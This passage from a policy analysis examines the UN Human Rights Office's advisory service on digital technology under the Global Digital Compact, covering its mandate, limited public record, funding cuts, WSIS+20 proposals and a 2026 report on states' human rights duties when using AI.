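The words "within existing mandate" support the same conclusion. They presuppose that the Office already has the authority it needs and make it difficult to argue that the Compact added any. Surasky reads similar words about the Human Rights Council in revision 3 as an attempt to stop anyone from using the Compact to expand the Council's mandate. That reading is plausible for paragraph 24 too, although no state has confirmed it.

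But the phrase also helps the Office because, by placing the service within the existing mandate, states accepted that advice on digital technology is part of the work they gave the High Commissioner in 1993. A government that objects to the Office advising on automated welfare decisions, for example, would now have to argue against a text it agreed to. States therefore confirmed one use of a mandate that the Office already had. The claim that the Compact gave OHCHR a mandate is wrong if "mandate" means a new task or a new claim on the regular budget.

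### Advice on a facial recognition law

An interior ministry is drafting a bill that would let the police compare live camera images from railway stations with a list of wanted people. The ministry has few lawyers who know the subject, and it would like the Office's advice before the bill goes to parliament.

The weak verb in the Compact makes almost no difference to this ministry. It can write to the Office under the general mandate of 1993 and needs no permission from other governments. Under the zero draft, it would have had to wait for the Secretary-General's proposal and the Assembly's decision before using the new service.

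Funding limits how many requests the Office can answer. Paragraph 24 does not oblige it to answer a request, let alone before the vote in parliament. If donors have paid for two advisers and twelve governments have asked for advice, the Office must choose among them, and a ministry with a simple question about data storage may lose out to one with a more dangerous bill.

If the Office does answer, it will probably ask who goes on the list, how long the police keep the faces of people who are not on it, and whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Since the Office wants a moratorium on such systems, its advisers may well begin by asking whether the police should use live facial recognition at all. The ministry is free to reject the advice, and parliament might never hear of it because paragraph 24 does not require anyone to publish it.

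A government can avoid such questions by never requesting the service. This is a serious limit, since the governments most likely to use facial recognition against their opponents have the least reason to request the Office's advice. The High Commissioner can still publicly criticise their laws under the general mandate, which is separate from giving advice on request.

The company selling the cameras, or a local rights group opposing them, has a less certain claim to the service's advice than the ministry does. Every draft from the zero draft to revision 3 would have covered both, because each listed the private sector and other stakeholders. The Compact lists no recipients, and the 1993 clause on advisory services concerns requests from states. An opponent could argue that states deleted the list to confine the service to governments. The Office could reply that its general task of promoting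 and protecting human rights includes advising companies and campaigners. The Office has the better argument, because states could have limited the service by adding the words "to governments" but chose not to.

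## What the advisory service has done since adoption

The Office was still setting up the advisory service when states adopted the Compact. In early July 2024, days before revision 3, it presented its report on human rights and new technologies to the Human Rights Council. *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024), Geneva Centre's summary of the session, records the finding that states and companies had "no clear path" for requesting detailed advice. They urgently needed this advice for new laws and large digital infrastructure projects, but made their requests ad hoc. The Office recommended the service that Guterres had proposed.

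Qatar, speaking for the Gulf Cooperation Council, agreed that mechanisms for advising states on technology and human rights needed financial support, but its statement included no pledge of money.

Five months after the adoption, the service was still being developed. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, held an event on internet shutdowns in Geneva on 25 February 2025, where Peggy Hicks, a director at the Office, spoke on the panel. The coalition's *UN HRC Side-Event* describes the Office as "developing" an advisory service to give guidance on regulatory standards.

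### The tracker's two milestones

The main public record of the service is its entry in the United Nations tracker, which listed two milestones in January 2026. The completed one is a side event on how the service could help carry out the Compact, which the Office held with the Freedom Online Coalition and the United Kingdom. This was probably not the February event, which was hosted by Estonia, the Maldives and Access Now. A side event can attract donors and requests, but it does not provide advice on bills, so this milestone is little evidence of whether the service works.

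The other milestone, still in progress, is to scale up the service "subject to available resources". The Office was to prepare fundraising materials and expand its pilots "on a narrow range of tech and human rights topics" in 2025, with a broader expansion to follow in 2026. The word "expanding" suggests that some pilots were already running. The entry does not list the topics, and the milestone has no deadline or target number of requests, so the Office could report progress after even a small expansion.

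The entry describes guidance for "governments and stakeholders", so the Office apparently believes it can still advise companies and campaigners, even though states deleted them from paragraph 24. No state has to accept that reading, and the Office may turn their requests away anyway because the pilot is small.

Neither the tracker nor the Office's mid-2025 report to the General Assembly names a government that has asked the service for advice. They also do not give the service's budget, donors or staff numbers. The Office's longer annual reports and donor appeals may contain more.

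The Office may have good reason not to publish some of this information. A ministry that asks whether its surveillance bill is lawful may not want the opposition to know that it has doubts. But the Office could publish how many requests it received, how many it answered and which subjects they concerned without identifying the ministries that asked. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much the pilot is used.

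### Zambia's cybercrime law and the Office's other work

The closest thing to a public case is Zambia, which led the Compact negotiations jointly with Sweden. In its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, OHCHR says that Zambia incorporated the Office's recommendations into the Cyber Crimes Act. The law, enacted in April 2025, includes provisions to protect children online.

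This is a meaningful result, since many UN recommendations never influence legislation. But the report does not mention the advisory service or specify whether Zambia asked for the advice and which recommendations it accepted. The sentence about Zambia would still be true if the government had accepted the advice on protecting children and ignored the advice on police powers.

The Office also had other ways of giving such advice. OHCHR's *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit*, submitted in December 2024, lists reviews of states' draft rules on digital technology, a project with the EU on regulation, and B-Tech, which gives guidance on applying the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies. The advisory service is not on the list. The service may have contributed to Zambia's law, but the law could just as well have come from the Office's ordinary work.

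The same caution applies to the other digital activities in the mid-2025 report, such as training journalists in Kosovo to deal with online hate speech and commenting on UNESCO's draft guidelines for AI in courts. It applies even more to the largest number available. In June 2026 Türk told diplomats in Geneva that the Office had influenced nearly 140 legal and policy reforms in 2025, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Launch of the UN Human Rights Report 2025*. That total covers every subject the Office works on, and Türk conceded that it is hard to say how far the Office was responsible for a reform.

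The label on a piece of advice matters because, if the Office merely moves its existing reviews of legislation under a new name, donors will see a growing service while governments get no more help than before. The service has achieved something when a ministry gets advice it would not otherwise have received, or gets advice in time for a vote when it would otherwise have come too late. No public case yet shows that the service has done either of these things.

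### Cuts to work that states had requested

The Office was trying to expand the service while cancelling other work. In a letter of 16 June 2025 to the President of the Human Rights Council, OHCHR (2025) listed 13 sets of activities it could not deliver in 2025 or 2026 and another five it could deliver only in part. Three of the 13 concerned digital technology: regional workshops and a report on children's safety online, a report on the cyberbullying of older people, and a report on internet access and digital divides. Türk added that resources for advisory and technical cooperation mandates had shrunk, and that the UN Secretariat had been told to cut its regular budget for 2026 by 20 per cent.

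Inter Press Service's *UN Human Rights Office Launches USD 400 million Appeal* (2026) reports that the General Assembly eventually approved a regular budget for the Office that was 10 per cent lower than in 2025. The Office could not be sure of receiving even that amount.

The Council had formally requested all 18 sets of activities in Türk's letter, so using "request" in paragraph 24, as campaigners wanted, would not have guaranteed the service any money. This weakens the case that dropping the word was the service's main problem.

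The Office still finds it harder to abandon work that states have requested, such as its project on children's safety. By January 2026 it had revived the project in a cheaper form, with consultations mostly online and a report due in March 2027, according to OHCHR's *Safety of the Child in the Digital Environment* (2026). Egypt, Singapore and four other states had led the resolution behind the project, and the Office had been in touch with the main sponsors of all the resolutions affected by the cuts.

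Requests can also lead to new staff. ACABQ (2025), the committee that advises the General Assembly on the budget, examined a proposal for $14.6 million and 25 new posts in 2026 to carry out five Council resolutions, including one that set up a working group to draft a treaty on the rights of older people. The Council's 2025 resolution on new technologies, 59/11, asked the Office for a report on AI but was not among the five.

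### Why donations suit this service badly

The outlook for voluntary funding is worse than when the Compact was adopted. At the June 2026 launch, Türk said the Office had received $262 million from donors in 2025, which is slightly more than earlier reports had suggested. He did not expect to get the $400 million requested for 2026 and hoped to match the 2025 total, but the projection at the time was about $212 million, $50 million less. The Office had already reduced its presence in 17 countries and carried out fewer than half as many monitoring missions in 2025 as in 2024.

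Because the service works on request, it needs staff in place before requests arrive, and donations are a poor way to pay them. Türk told the diplomats that money often arrives towards the end of the year. That would be too late for a parliament voting on a data protection bill in March, for example.

Suppose a donor pays for one adviser from January to December. In September, a ministry sends the adviser a bill on digital identity cards, and the adviser and the ministry spend the autumn narrowing the list of agencies that may search the database. In February, after the grant has ended, the interior minister adds the police to the list, and nobody who worked on the earlier draft is left at the Office to object. A regular-budget post would normally have continued into the new year, though a cash shortage could have left it empty too.

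Donors can also tie their money to a purpose, which UN officials call earmarking. In the appeal for 2026, Türk asked for more "unearmarked and timely contributions" so that the Office could respond quickly. For example, if a donor pays only for advice on elections in West Africa, a Central Asian ministry that is buying a biometric border system may have to wait, even if its plans are more dangerous. Spain told the June meeting that it had increased the unearmarked share of its contribution. The service needs unearmarked money most, but it must compete for it with the Office's other work.

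Donations create a further difficulty because a government whose companies export surveillance cameras might pay for advice to the governments that buy them. There is no evidence that this has happened, and advisers can resist pressure from donors. But a ministry advised to buy more or fewer cameras is entitled to know who paid for the advice, so the service should publish the names of its donors even if it keeps its clients confidential.

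Voluntary funding is still reasonable for a pilot because it is fast, but it is less reasonable for a service that governments are supposed to rely on while they write laws.

### The Office's proposals for WSIS+20

In 2025 the Office sought a firmer role through WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The summit's follow-up is organised in "Action Lines", themes such as access, security and ethics for which particular UN agencies are responsible. The Office was not one of the main agencies. In a written contribution, it offered to help lead the Action Lines, especially the one on ethics, and said it was ready for a "formalized role". It also called for adequate resources for the UN human rights system to support governments.

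The contribution also addressed the test for restricting freedom of expression. The Office thought an early outline of the review's outcome described the limits too loosely, and it proposed wording that would require restrictions to be exceptional, lawful, necessary and proportionate. This time, the first full draft included the test's main principles, though the Office cannot take all the credit because others had asked for the same thing.

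In October the Office commented on that draft in *WSIS + 20 Stakeholder Consultation on Zero Draft*. It welcomed the role that the draft already gave it. It proposed that States request the Office to contribute to all the Action Lines, and that they link the Human Rights Council to the summit's follow-up, including the Internet Governance Forum. It also proposed an annual report to the Forum and the Council on human rights and the information society.

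The Office wanted states to request an annual report, a stronger step than a year earlier, when they had only acknowledged its advisory service. The report would also have given the Office something to show donors and budget committees regularly, though Türk's June letter had just made clear how vulnerable reports are to cuts.

The three proposals would have helped the advisory service indirectly, by giving other UN agencies a reason to bring in the Office when they work with governments on digital policy. An agency helping a country to digitise its welfare payments, for instance, could have sent the ministry to the Office for advice on privacy and appeals. None of the proposals would have funded the service or put it under the summit's follow-up. They show what the Office wanted two months before states adopted the outcome in December 2025. The outcome's effect on the Office's authority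 depends on whether states requested work from the Office or only recognised its role again.

### The 2026 report on AI

The Office submitted the report that resolution 59/11 asked for (A/HRC/62/33) to the Human Rights Council's 62nd session. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* gives its publication date as 18 June 2026. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* says an unedited version came out first, so the date may differ between versions.

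The report concerns what governments must do about AI. Most earlier UN work on human rights due diligence was about companies, but here the Office treats it as a duty of states. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the argument relies on older international law, including environmental law, under which a state must act on harm that it knows about or ought to know about. For example, a welfare ministry that buys fraud detection software could not claim that it had no way to foresee the software wrongly flagging poor families if researchers had already documented such errors in similar systems.

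According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the Office's recommendations include public registers of the AI systems that governments use, independent audits, and a right to contest decisions made with AI and have a human review them. The Office also wants binding human rights standards for public procurement, because many systems enter government through contracts with private companies. It says governments should not use a system in areas such as policing, border control or welfare if they cannot sufficiently reduce the risks.

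An adviser who meets a welfare ministry can now go through a published list of steps and explain why the ministry may need to cancel a purchase. In 2023 the Office had mostly called for bans and moratoriums, which are little help to an official who has to write a tender on a short deadline.

In its report, the Office recommends that states engage with its advisory services on human rights in the digital space when they develop laws and policies. García Salamanca objects that the report proposes no binding way to make states comply, and does not explain how to deal with governments that lack the will or the skills to assess risks. The objection is right about unwilling governments, since no government has to ask for advice. But the service could help those that lack only the skills, such as a willing ministry with too few lawyers.

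But the recommendation comes from the Office, not from states, and comes with no funding. Six days before the Padova centre's publication date, Türk told donors that voluntary income was on course to fall.
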